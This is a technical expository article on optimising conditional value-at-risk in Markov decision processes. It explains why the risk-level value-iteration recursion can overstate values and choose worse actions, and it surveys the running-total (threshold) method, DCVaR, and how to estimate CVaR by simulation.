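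Godbout and Durand's corollary on exact representation covers only Markov policies, but they later apply it to optimal history-based policies in general. This does not affect their counterexamples, because every policy in the running example is Markov.

The last open question is how to detect a gap without first computing the static CVaR. The test needs the tail shares, and finding them takes about as much work as computing the static CVaR. Godbout and Durand suggest comparing all the risk-dependent policies that produce the same behaviour from a given starting level. These policies all have the same static CVaR, and none of their recursion values can be below it, so the lowest value is the closest. If any policy in the group has no gap, the lowest value is exact. For instance, at α = 0.5 the a1/a2 policy has a value of 100, but its group also contains "always a2", which has the correct value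 of 0. However, the shared-state example shows that a group may contain no gap-free policy, and then even the lowest value is too high.

A simpler check works when the induced policy is Markov, meaning the agent takes only one action in each state it reaches. Running the recursion again with those actions fixed gives the exact static CVaR, and any drop from the original value is the gap. If the actions depend on history, the recursion would need a separate entry for every history, so it may be easier to simulate the policy many times and average its worst returns.

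## Does the gap lead to worse decisions?

The gap can lead to worse decisions because the optimisation algorithm that Chow and colleagues proposed ranks policies by their recursion values, and the gap can differ between policies. In the running example at α = 0.5, "always a3" has a value of 50 and no gap, while the policy that switches between a1 and a2 has a value of 100 and a gap of 100. The algorithm ranks the switching policy higher, although its return has a CVaR of 0, compared with 50 for "always a3".

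### Value iteration over states and risk levels

Value iteration is a standard method that starts with a guess for the value of every state and improves it with repeated backward passes. Chow and colleagues keep a value for every pair of state and risk level. For rewards, and without discounting, each pass computes

V(s, y) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over ξ of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′) × ξ(s′) × [ R(s′) + V(s′, y′) ], where y′ = y × ξ(s′)

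P and R are those of action a. The formula is the same as the recursion for a given policy, except that it takes the maximum over actions, so the algorithm picks the action with the highest value at each state and level. The agent starts at level α and follows the stored actions, updating its level in the usual way.

Chow and colleagues are right that, with a discount factor below 1, the values converge to a unique solution, because each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor. But three of their other claims do not hold in general: that the solution equals the best static CVaR any history-based policy can reach, that the agent described above attains it, and that a single run gives the optimal policy for every starting level.

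### The faulty step

For a fixed policy, the decomposition theorem gives the static CVaR as a minimum over reweightings. The best static CVaR is therefore the largest such minimum over all policies.

For each reweighting, the algorithm picks the best action in each state at the level the reweighting gives that state, then takes the minimum over reweightings. Once the reweighting is fixed, the choices in different states don't affect each other, so picking the best action in each state amounts to picking the best whole policy for that reweighting. The algorithm has therefore swapped the maximum over policies and the minimum over reweightings.

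The table shows both orders for the running example at α = 0.5. Each entry is the total for one action when the adversary sets the level in s1 as shown.

| Level in s1 | a1 | a2 | a3 | Highest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Lowest in the column | 0 | 0 | 50 | |

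In the correct order, the agent commits to a column and the adversary picks the lowest entry in it, so the agent can get at most 50. In the swapped order, the adversary commits to a row and the agent picks the highest entry in it, so the adversary can't push the value below 100. Hau and colleagues traced the swap to a single equality in the derivation and proved that the equality can fail. They say that comments from Yinlam Chow, the original paper's lead author, inspired their work.

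The proofs by Chow and colleagues contain the mistake in more than one place. To show that the algorithm's value is attainable, they extend a policy backwards by one step and assume that its later part is optimal at whatever level the adversary chooses, but a fixed plan usually can't be optimal at every level. To show that the resulting agent is optimal, they state that, by the decomposition theorem, the recursion value of any risk-dependent policy equals the CVaR of its induced policy, which amounts to assuming that the evaluation gap is always zero.

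The other half of their argument is correct: the algorithm's value is never below the best static CVaR.

### What the algorithm chooses in the running example

From any starting level between 0.25 and 0.75, the agent reaches s1 at a level of exactly 0.5, where a1 and a2 tie, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule. Hau and colleagues break the tie in favor of a1, and Godbout and Durand break it in favor of a2.

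| Starting level α | Algorithm's value | Best action and its CVaR | CVaR if the tie goes to a1 | CVaR if the tie goes to a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33 | a2: 0 | −133 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 75 | a3: 12.5 | −50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | a3: 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 117 | a3: 75 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 129 | a1: 100 | 100 | 57 |

The algorithm never plays a3, although a3 is the single best action for starting levels between 0.375 and 0.6875, so in that range it chooses wrongly however it breaks the tie. Between 0.25 and 0.375, breaking the tie in favour of a1 is also a mistake. At α = 0.3 it gives the agent a CVaR of −133, while an agent that ignored CVaR and just avoided the worst case would take a2 and never get less than 0.

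In a process with a single decision, like this one, the algorithm's policy can have a gap only if actions tie at the level the agent reaches. Each action's total is a convex function of the level, so if one action were strictly best at the lowest point of the "highest in the row" column, that point would also be the lowest point of the action's own column. The algorithm's value would then be that action's true CVaR. A better tie-breaking rule would not be enough, since a3 is not one of the tied actions.

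### The gap limits the loss

The algorithm's value is at least as high as the best static CVaR, and the gap is the difference between that value and the CVaR of the policy's return. The policy's CVaR therefore falls short of the best by at most the gap. At α = 0.5, the gap is 100 and the shortfall is 50.

This gives a practical check, which is to run the algorithm's policy many times from the chosen starting level, average the worst fraction α of the returns, and subtract that average from the algorithm's value. Apart from sampling error, no policy can improve on this one's CVaR by more than the difference, so a difference of zero means the policy is optimal. When the objective is a reward, interpolating between grid levels never lowers the algorithm's value, so the bound still holds on a grid but is looser.

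This guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. Other risk-dependent policies can have no gap and still be poor, because their values can be lower than the best static CVaR.

A policy can also have a gap and still be optimal. In the earlier example with a reward of 6 or 0 followed by a shared state, the best plan at α = 0.5 plays a after the 6 and b after the 0, for a CVaR of 0.5. No risk-dependent policy without a gap can reproduce this plan. Value iteration stores a at levels below 7/12 and b at levels above, and the two tie at 7/12. The agent arrives in the shared state at level 5/12 after the 6 and at 7/12 after the 0. If it breaks the tie at 7/12 by playing b, it follows the best plan exactly, although the algorithm's value is 0.83 instead of 0.5. If it plays a there instead, the CVaR drops to 0.

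### How large the loss can be

Hau and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit. Replacing the 600s in a1 with a larger amount M makes a1 pay −M with probability 1/4 and M with probability 3/4. At level 0.5 in s1, a1's gains and losses still cancel, so a1 ties with a2 and the algorithm's value remains 100. But the static CVaR of a1 at α = 0.5 is 150 − M/4. This is lower than a3's by M/4 − 100, which is 50 when M is 600 and 650 when M is 3,000.

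If the tie goes to a2 instead, the shortfall stays at 50 for every M. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would multiply that shortfall too, but the problem would otherwise be the same. The result for a1 is more worrying because only one action's stakes grow, and the algorithm's value doesn't reflect that growth.

The loss can also occur at any starting level strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose s1 has probability q instead of 1/2. For every α between q/2 and 1 − 3q/4, the agent still reaches s1 at level 0.5 and loses at least (M/4 − 100) × q/α by taking a1 there. As q shrinks, this range of starting levels grows to cover everything between 0 and 1. With q = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the loss is again M/4 − 100. The agent then visits s1 in one run out of 20 and can lose a large amount there, which is the kind of problem people use CVaR for.

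### Which later work relied on the claim

Hau and colleagues list several papers that adopted the optimality claim. Silvestr Stanko and Karel Macek proposed a faster version of the algorithm. I Ge Jin and co-authors used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers. Marc Rigter and co-authors extended it, without a proof, to problems in which the agent is uncertain about the transition probabilities. Margaret Chapman and co-authors applied the result to safety analysis but hinted that the swap might not be valid.

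Ding and Feinberg, in *CVaR Optimization for MDPs*, removed the grid by storing y × V(s, y) exactly, as a list of straight segments. They state that their algorithm always outputs an optimal policy, but their equations contain the same swap, so in the running example at α = 0.5 the equations also give 100 and never select a3. They also describe a game in which the agent cannot observe the risk level. This game is closer to the original problem than the equations they solve.

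These methods can still produce good policies even though their optimality theorem is false. Chow and colleagues tested their method on a map with 80 obstacles. They computed a CVaR policy at α = 0.11 and a policy that minimised average cost, then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times. The average-cost policy failed in more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only about 4% higher. The experiment had no exact solution for comparison, so it doesn't show how close the CVaR policy was to the best one.

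### Why the swap is valid for value-at-risk

The same kind of recursion does find optimal policies for value-at-risk if it is defined as the upper quantile, the highest z such that the return falls below z with probability at most α.

That definition leads to a different decomposition. The probability that the return falls below z is the average, over the next states, of the probability from each state. This average is at most α exactly when a planner can give each state an allowance at least as large as that state's probability, with the allowances averaging at most α. Each choice of allowances with an average of at most α gives every next state a value-at-risk at its own allowance, and the overall value-at-risk is the largest that the lowest of these can be.

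The allowances act as risk levels, but the planner chooses them to make the result as high as possible, whereas in CVaR an adversary chooses the levels to make it as low as possible. Optimising the policy adds a second maximisation, and the order of two maximisations does not matter. The planner can therefore choose the best action in each state separately for given allowances, since raising one state's value never lowers the minimum across states.

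In the running example at α = 0.25, the planner can give s1 an allowance of 0.5 and s2 an allowance of 0. At level 0.5 in s1, the value-at-risk is 600 for a1, 0 for a2 and 400 for a3, so the agent takes a1. State s2 pays 200, so the overall value is 200, which is the true value-at-risk of "always a1". The algorithm optimizes value-at-risk correctly, but the agent accepts a one-in-eight chance of losing 600 because this objective does not account for the size of losses in the tail.

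Hau and colleagues prove the result for any finite number of steps. They also correct an earlier recursion, which Xiaocheng Li and co-authors claimed would maximise the lower quantile but which maximises the upper one. The lower quantile needs a slightly different rule, in which the allowances average strictly less than α.

### Why entropic value-at-risk fails earlier

For entropic value-at-risk, a related but more conservative risk measure than CVaR, the recursion by Xinyi Ni and Lifeng Lai is wrong even when there are no decisions to make. It uses the CVaR rule for updating the level, but entropic value-at-risk limits the adversary's total distortion of the probabilities, measured by relative entropy.

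Hau and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally likely states that pay 1 and 0, where the recursion gives 1/3 instead of about 0.14. The copied rule sets a state's new level to α times its factor. Levels can't exceed 1, so at α = 0.75 the factor is at most 4/3, and the adversary can raise the probability of the state that pays 0 only from 1/2 to 2/3. The real limit on total distortion would allow a probability of about 0.86.

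Hau and colleagues derived a correct decomposition in which the adversary has one budget of −log α. It uses part of the budget to change the probabilities of the next states and the rest for distortion within those states, weighted by the new probabilities. Ni and Lai's rule is one permitted way to divide the budget. An adversary limited to that division can do no more damage than one free to choose, so the recursion's value is either exact or too high.

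The corrected version still fails for optimisation, because the adversary's minimum again conflicts with the agent's maximum.

| Risk measure | Recursion for a fixed policy | Recursion that also picks the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk (upper quantile) | Exact | Exact |
| CVaR | Exact | Can be too high and pick worse actions |
| Entropic value-at-risk, Ni and Lai's rule | Can be too high | Can be too high and pick worse actions |
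| Entropic value-at-risk, corrected rule | Exact | Can be too high and pick worse actions |

### No single policy suits every starting level

In some processes, no single risk-dependent policy is optimal at every starting risk level, so no algorithm can find one.

Godbout and Durand's proof relies on the conflict described earlier. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the level in s1 that evaluates the best plan correctly is always 0.5, but the best action is different each time. Other pairs of starting levels also conflict. For example, 0.3 and 0.8 both lead to a level of 0.6 in s1, where the best action is a2 for 0.3 and a1 for 0.8.

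The proof is incomplete because it assumes that the agent reaches s1 at the level that gives its plan the correct value, and a policy with a gap can arrive at another level. For example, a policy could play a2 in s1 at levels up to 0.5, a3 at exactly 0.6, and a1 at all other levels. From α = 0.5, its lowest total is 70, at level 0.6, so the agent arrives at that level and plays a3, the best action, although the policy's recursion value is 20 too high. From α = 0.25, the agent arrives at level 0.5 and plays a2, which is also best. The policy is therefore optimal at both starting levels, even though Godbout and Durand's argument requires it to play a3 at level 0.5.

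Two starting levels, 0.25 and 0.75, are enough to close the loophole.

1. **Starting at 0.25, the policy must play a2 in s1 at level 0.5.** The best plan is a2, with a CVaR of 0 against −100 for a3 and −200 for a1. The levels in s1 and s2 add up to 0.5, so the level x in s1 is at most 0.5. If the policy plays a2 at x, the total is 200 − 400x, which is above 0 for any x below 0.5. At x = 0.5, the total is 0 under a1 or a2 and −100 under a3. The adversary therefore always prefers 0.5 to any lower level at which the policy plays a2, and the agent can end up playing a2 only if the policy does so at 0.5.
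2. **Starting at 0.75, the agent then never plays a1.** The best plan is now a1, with a CVaR of 133.3 against 100 for a3 and 66.7 for a2. The levels in s1 and s2 add up to 1.5, so x is between 0.5 and 1. At x = 0.5 the policy plays a2, and the total is (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 200) ÷ 1.5 = 133.3. If the policy plays a1 at a higher level, the total there is 266.7x, which is more than 133.3. The adversary will not choose such a level when 0.5 gives it a lower total. The agent plays a2, or a3 if the policy uses a3 at a level with a still lower total, and its CVaR is at most 100.

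Neither step assumes anything about the gap, so allowing policies with a gap doesn't help. Allowing policies for which the adversary's minimum doesn't exist doesn't help either, because the agent then has no levels to follow.

The theorem shows that a single policy optimal for every starting level does not always exist. One does exist when the same plan is best at every level. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, which gives up the main saving that the recursion seemed to offer. Training for one level doesn't fix value iteration, which misses a3 at α = 0.5 even when that is the only starting level of interest.

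## How can static CVaR be optimised without the gap?

The evaluation gap arises because the risk-level recursion swaps a maximum over policies with a minimum over reweightings. The threshold form of CVaR avoids this problem. It takes a maximum over a threshold z, and two maximums can change places without affecting the result:

best static CVaR = the maximum over z of { z − (1/α) × the lowest E[(z − Z)⁺] that any policy can reach }

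Once z is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average amount by which its return falls short of z. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) uses this idea to turn the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with a larger state.

### The running-total method

1. Choose a target z for the total return.
2. Add the remaining target to the state. It starts at z and falls by each reward the agent collects. With a discount factor, the agent also divides it by that factor at every step.
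3. Work backwards from the end, where the penalty is the remaining target if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For every state and remaining target, pick the action with the lowest average penalty.
4. Compute z minus 1/α times the average penalty at the start, and keep the target for which this is highest.

Step 3 can use standard backward induction because the penalty is a plain average. Step 4 only needs to check targets that equal a possible return, because the best target for any policy is the value-at-risk of its return.

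In the running example, a target below 0 can't be best, because the value never exceeds the target and a2 already reaches 0. The table lists the other four candidates.

| Target z | Shortfall of a1 in s1 | a2 | a3 | Average shortfall at the start | Value at α = 0.25 | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | **0** | 50 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 | **150** | 75 | −100 | **50** | 100 |
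| 400 | **250** | 400 | **250** | 225 | −500 | −50 | 100 |
| 600 | **300** | 600 | 450 | 350 | −800 | −100 | **133** |

With a target of z = 200, the return of 200 from s2 has no shortfall. In s1, a3 falls short by 300 half the time, so its average shortfall is 150, compared with 200 for both a1 and a2. The agent therefore takes a3. The average shortfall from the start is then 75, which gives 200 − 2 × 75 = 50, the best static CVaR. With a target of 0, the agent takes a2 and the result is 0, while a target of 400 gives −50.

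The value for a target is never higher than the CVaR of the policy that the target selects, so a badly chosen target can make a policy look riskier than it is, but not safer. At z = 400, for instance, a1 and a3 tie for the best value, −50, but their CVaRs are 0 and 50.

The shortfalls don't depend on α, so one backward pass is enough for every starting risk level. The best actions for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are a2, a3 and a1, respectively. The correct risk level in s1 is the same in all three cases, but the remaining targets there are 0, 200 and 600, so a policy that uses the remaining target can choose a different action in each case.

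### Why the agent doesn't change its mind

The first transition gives zero reward, so an agent that starts with a target of 200 still has that target when it reaches s1. There, action a3 has a shortfall of 150, compared with 200 for the other actions, so the agent takes a3 as planned.

In general, today's average shortfall is the average of tomorrow's average shortfalls, so a plan that is better in one state and equal in the others is also better today. Bäuerle and Ott describe their method as giving a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR.

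The agent's preference reverses because it chooses a new target. If it recomputes the CVaR at 0.5 in s1, the old target is worth 200 − 2 × 150 = −100, while a target of 0 with a2 and a target of 600 with a1 are each worth 0. The agent therefore abandons the old target and no longer chooses a3, which was the best choice under that target.

The remaining target also reflects past rewards when they matter. In the earlier example, the agent receives 6 or 0 and then reaches a shared state, where action a gives 2 or −2 and action b gives 8 or −3. The best target at α = 0.5 is 4. After the 6, the remaining target is −2. Action a can't fall short of it, while b has an average shortfall of 0.5, so the agent plays a. After the 0, the remaining target is 4, and the average shortfall is 4 for a and 3.5 for b, so the agent plays b. The average shortfall at the start is therefore 1.75, and the best CVaR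 is 4 − 2 × 1.75 = 0.5.

### What the method costs

Unlike a risk level, the remaining target has no fixed range, and discounting can make it grow quickly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a target of 10 becomes 82 after 20 steps without reward. Limits on the return narrow the search for the starting target. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the method for agents that learn their rewards from human judgements, some of which are corrupted. Its returns lie between −B and B, so it searches only for starting targets in that range.

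Another drawback is that the agent gets very little feedback while it learns. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that the reward in the enlarged problem is 0 at every step except the last, when it is minus the agent's shortfall. An agent that learns from experience then has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the penalty. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from sampled runs, have a related problem because they learn only from the worst runs when optimising CVaR. At α = 0.05, they ignore 19 runs out of 20.

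The search over targets can also fail. In the running example at α = 0.5, the value is 0 for every target z from 0 to 100, then rises to 50 at z = 200. A search that starts at z = 50 and follows the slope stops there, because the slope is zero, and returns a2.

Miller and Yang (2015), in *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time*, give conditions under which the search for the target cannot get stuck at a local optimum. They then find the target by gradient descent, solving an ordinary control problem for each target they try. If the cost depends only on the final state, the target stays fixed during a run, so they don't need to add it to the state. If costs also accrue along the way, the state must include the total so far.

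Each starting level needs its own target. A full table over states and targets covers every level, but a learning agent that trains on one target at a time produces a policy for only one level.

### Rewarding progress towards the target

Two papers from 2026 address the lack of feedback by rewarding the agent for progress. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, by Aneri Muni and colleagues, gives the agent a new reward at each step, equal to the amount by which the original reward reduces the shortfall it would have if the run stopped there. In the shared-state example with a target of 4, receiving the 6 gives a new reward of 4 at once, because the shortfall drops from 4 to 0. Receiving the 0 gives a new reward of 0, and a later −3 gives −3. Without discounting, the new rewards over a run add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one. The starting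 shortfall is fixed, so the best policy stays the same.

The change also fixes a defect in Bäuerle and Ott's recursion for problems that never end. That recursion adds no reward at any step and only multiplies the next value by the discount factor, so a table of zeros satisfies it, and an algorithm that starts from zeros never leaves them. The true solution has no lower limit as the target grows, and Muni and colleagues show that the original recursion's only bounded solution is zero. With the new rewards, the only bounded solution is the correct one.

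They also limit the range of the remaining target. If the target is above every return the agent can still collect, every run falls short and the agent should maximise the mean. If it is below every return the agent can still collect, no run falls short and all actions are equally good. Targets outside this range therefore need no entries of their own.

The grid of targets is evenly spaced within the range. Rounding targets to the grid gives a value that is too low or too high, depending on the direction of rounding. The policy from the rounding that gives the low value has a CVaR at least as high as its computed value, which is the opposite of what happens with the evaluation gap.

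Their bound on the error is the grid spacing times γ/(1 − γ), divided by α, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, rewards lie between −10 and 0, and the grid has 5,000 points, the bound is about 1.5 at α = 1 but about 150 at α = 0.01. Returns range only from −200 to 0, so the bound guarantees very little at small α, though the actual error may be much smaller.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small map where a robot loses 1 for every step and 10 for entering a crater, and sometimes slips in the wrong direction. They used 5,000 grid points and ran two algorithms with 10 random seeds each. One knew the transition probabilities, and the other learned from experience. The learning algorithm used every observed transition to update all targets at once, since the next remaining target can be calculated from the current one and the reward.

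A single run of either algorithm gave policies for levels α from 0.01 to 1. At small α, both algorithms' policies had better CVaR than the mean-maximising policy, and they entered fewer craters as α fell. The two algorithms agreed closely except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer path. Both algorithms were tabular, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with neural networks.

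Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, apply the same kind of payment to a wider class of static risk measures and ask how much data an agent needs. In their setting, the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities but can sample the next state for any state and action. Costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples that guarantees a policy within ε of the best grows in proportion to

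(number of states) × (number of actions) × T⁴ × L² ÷ ε²

Here T is the number of steps, and L is the steepness of the function that the risk measure applies to the total cost. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so the bound grows with 1/α², and lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies it by 100. The bound gives an amount of data that is always enough, but many problems may need far less.

### Learning with neural networks

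Moghimi and Ku's 2025 algorithm optimises spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.2. Their agent learns the whole distribution of the return, and its state includes the reward and discount accumulated so far.

A spectral measure needs many targets, and searching through all their combinations takes too much computation. Moghimi and Ku instead take the quantiles of the current policy's return as targets, find the best policy for those targets, and repeat. They prove that the objective never gets worse between rounds, but it may not reach its best value. In the running example at α = 0.5, starting from a1 gives a target of 200, which leads to a3 and a CVaR of 50. Starting from a2 gives a target of 0, for which a2 is already the best action, so the process stops at a CVaR of 0.

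They compared several agents on a simulated lunar landing with wind. The table shows average results over the random seeds.

| What the agent optimised | Mean return | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary agent | 32.7 | 3.8 | −24.8 |
| Mean, with the running total | 27.4 | 10.2 | −8.1 |
| Static CVaR at 0.2 | 22.3 | 3.4 | −13.5 |
| CVaR at 0.2, re-evaluated at every step | 18.5 | −2.7 | −18.8 |
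| Half mean, half static CVaR at 0.2 | 31.7 | 14.2 | −2.9 |

The agent trained for static CVaR at 0.2 did worse on that measure than two agents that gave weight to the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this mainly to "blindness to success", which means that an agent that looks only at the worst outcomes learns nothing from the good ones. But the standard deviations across seeds in the last column range from 14 to 32, so the ranking is uncertain.

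Their trading test was less noisy. At level 0.5, the static agent reached a CVaR of 0.27, against 0.14 for the agent that re-evaluated at every step. At level 0.2, the re-evaluating agent did slightly better (−0.17 against −0.21), though its mean return was lower (0.40 against 0.56). An exact objective therefore doesn't ensure the best result when the agent learns from a limited number of runs.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, describe a related weakness. Once an agent has collected enough, pure CVaR no longer distinguishes between its options. After the agent receives 6 in the shared-state example, the remaining target is −2, so every action that never loses more than 2 has a shortfall of 0, whether it can win 2 or 1,000.

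Their paper is mainly about discounting. Most methods multiply a reward's weight by the same factor for each step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, which matches some human choices better, that factor rises over time. Someone may prefer 1 dollar today to 1.10 tomorrow, but 1.10 dollars in 366 days to 1 dollar in 365. This is another kind of preference reversal. The remedy is similar, which is to fix the objective at the start and add the missing information, here the time step, to the state.

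Moghimi and colleagues combine this with the running total and prove that backward induction finds the best policy when the number of steps is known. They then search a grid of starting targets. For CVaR, they bound the loss from this search by (1 + 1/α)/2 times the grid spacing, which is 10.5 times the spacing at α = 0.05.

They also trained agents with hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games, with three seeds per game. The agent that took the time step into account beat one that didn't in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. This supports their treatment of discounting but isn't evidence about CVaR.

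### Changing the objective to fit the recursion

The alternative is to keep the risk-level recursion and redefine what it optimises. Hau and colleagues refuted Ding and Feinberg's earlier claim that the recursion finds the best static CVaR. Feinberg and Ding now treat the recursion's optimal value as the optimum of a different risk measure, dynamically augmented CVaR (DCVaR), in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (2022, revised March 2026).

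Feinberg and Ding consider a game between an agent and an adversary who sets the risk levels. In static CVaR, the adversary responds to the agent's complete plan, so its current choice can depend on what the agent will do later. Feinberg and Ding find this unnatural. In DCVaR, the adversary may use only strategies that are optimal in the game where the agent sees the risk level and plays as well as possible. The DCVaR of a plan is its lowest mean return against such an adversary.

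In the running example at α = 0.5, the adversary's only optimal first move is to leave the probabilities of s1 and s2 unchanged, which keeps the level at 0.5 in both states. At that level, a1 and a2 have value 0 in s1, and a3 has value −100. Averaging these with the value of 200 in s2 gives a DCVaR of 100 for a1 and a2, and 50 for a3.

The best DCVaR equals the optimal value of the recursion, so value iteration on a grid of risk levels between 0 and 1 computes it correctly. In the example, a2 has a better DCVaR than a3 both at the start and in s1, so the preferences are consistent. Feinberg and Ding provide an algorithm that turns the solution into an ordinary policy. The agent doesn't observe the risk level after the start, so the algorithm infers it from the rewards and the slopes of the value function. The abstract of *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs and Uncertainty Quantifications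 for Robust MDPs* (2025) calls DCVaR "more natural than static CVaR" and free of time inconsistency. It also describes DCVaR as a flexible version of nested CVaR, because the risk level changes with gains and losses instead of staying at α.

The drawback is that DCVaR doesn't measure the worst part of a plan's return. The worst half of a2's runs return 0, yet its DCVaR is 100. An agent that maximises DCVaR picks a1 or a2, which both have a static CVaR of 0, over a3, whose static CVaR is 50.

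The DCVaR of a plan also depends on actions that the plan never takes. Removing a1 changes the adversary's best first move, and the level in s1 becomes 0.625.

| Plan | Static CVaR | DCVaR | DCVaR without a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Always a2 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
| Always a3 | 50 | 50 | 75 |

Removing an option that a2 never uses lowers the DCVaR of a2 by 25, although a2's return distribution does not change. A bank that reported DCVaR as the risk of its portfolio would have to change the figure whenever a trade it never intended to make became impossible.

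Whether DCVaR is more natural depends on what the adversary represents. In static CVaR, the adversary is only a device for finding the average of the worst outcomes, and that average depends on the agent's whole plan. Someone who cares about the worst 5% of patients or trading years therefore has no reason to limit the adversary's information. The limit makes more sense if the adversary represents a real opponent who must act without knowing the agent's later decisions.

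Feinberg and Ding also suggest using DCVaR for performance guarantees on static CVaR. With rewards, a policy's DCVaR is an upper bound on its static CVaR, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy is safe.

### Checking a policy by simulation

Simulating a policy shows its actual static CVaR, whichever method produced it. The simulation should use the same starting level or target, grid and tie-breaking rule as the real agent, since the tie-breaking rule alone can change the CVaR greatly.

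The threshold form gives the sampling error. For a fixed z, the estimate is z minus 1/α times the average shortfall over n runs. This is a plain average, so its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

standard deviation of the shortfall ÷ (α × √n)

At most a fraction α of the runs return less than the value-at-risk. If the losses beyond that point stay about the same size as α shrinks, the number of runs needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. The next table assumes normally distributed returns and a target standard error of 5% of the return's standard deviation.

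| α | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 400 |
| 0.5 | 550 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 8,400 |
| 0.001 | 58,000 |

Muni and colleagues used 10,000 runs per policy for levels down to 0.01, which is about enough by this measure.

Estimating CVaR takes more runs when large losses are rare. Suppose a policy loses 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns 0. Its CVaR at 0.01 is −100. The standard error of the estimate is about 32 with 10,000 runs and 10 with 100,000. With only 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no loss, which would make the policy look perfectly safe.

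Averaging the worst runs also overestimates CVaR slightly on average, because it in effect picks the z that gives the highest estimate for that sample. Taking z from a separate batch of runs, or from the running-total method, and then estimating the shortfall on new runs removes this upward bias. The new estimate is on average at or below the true CVaR, so any remaining bias is cautious.
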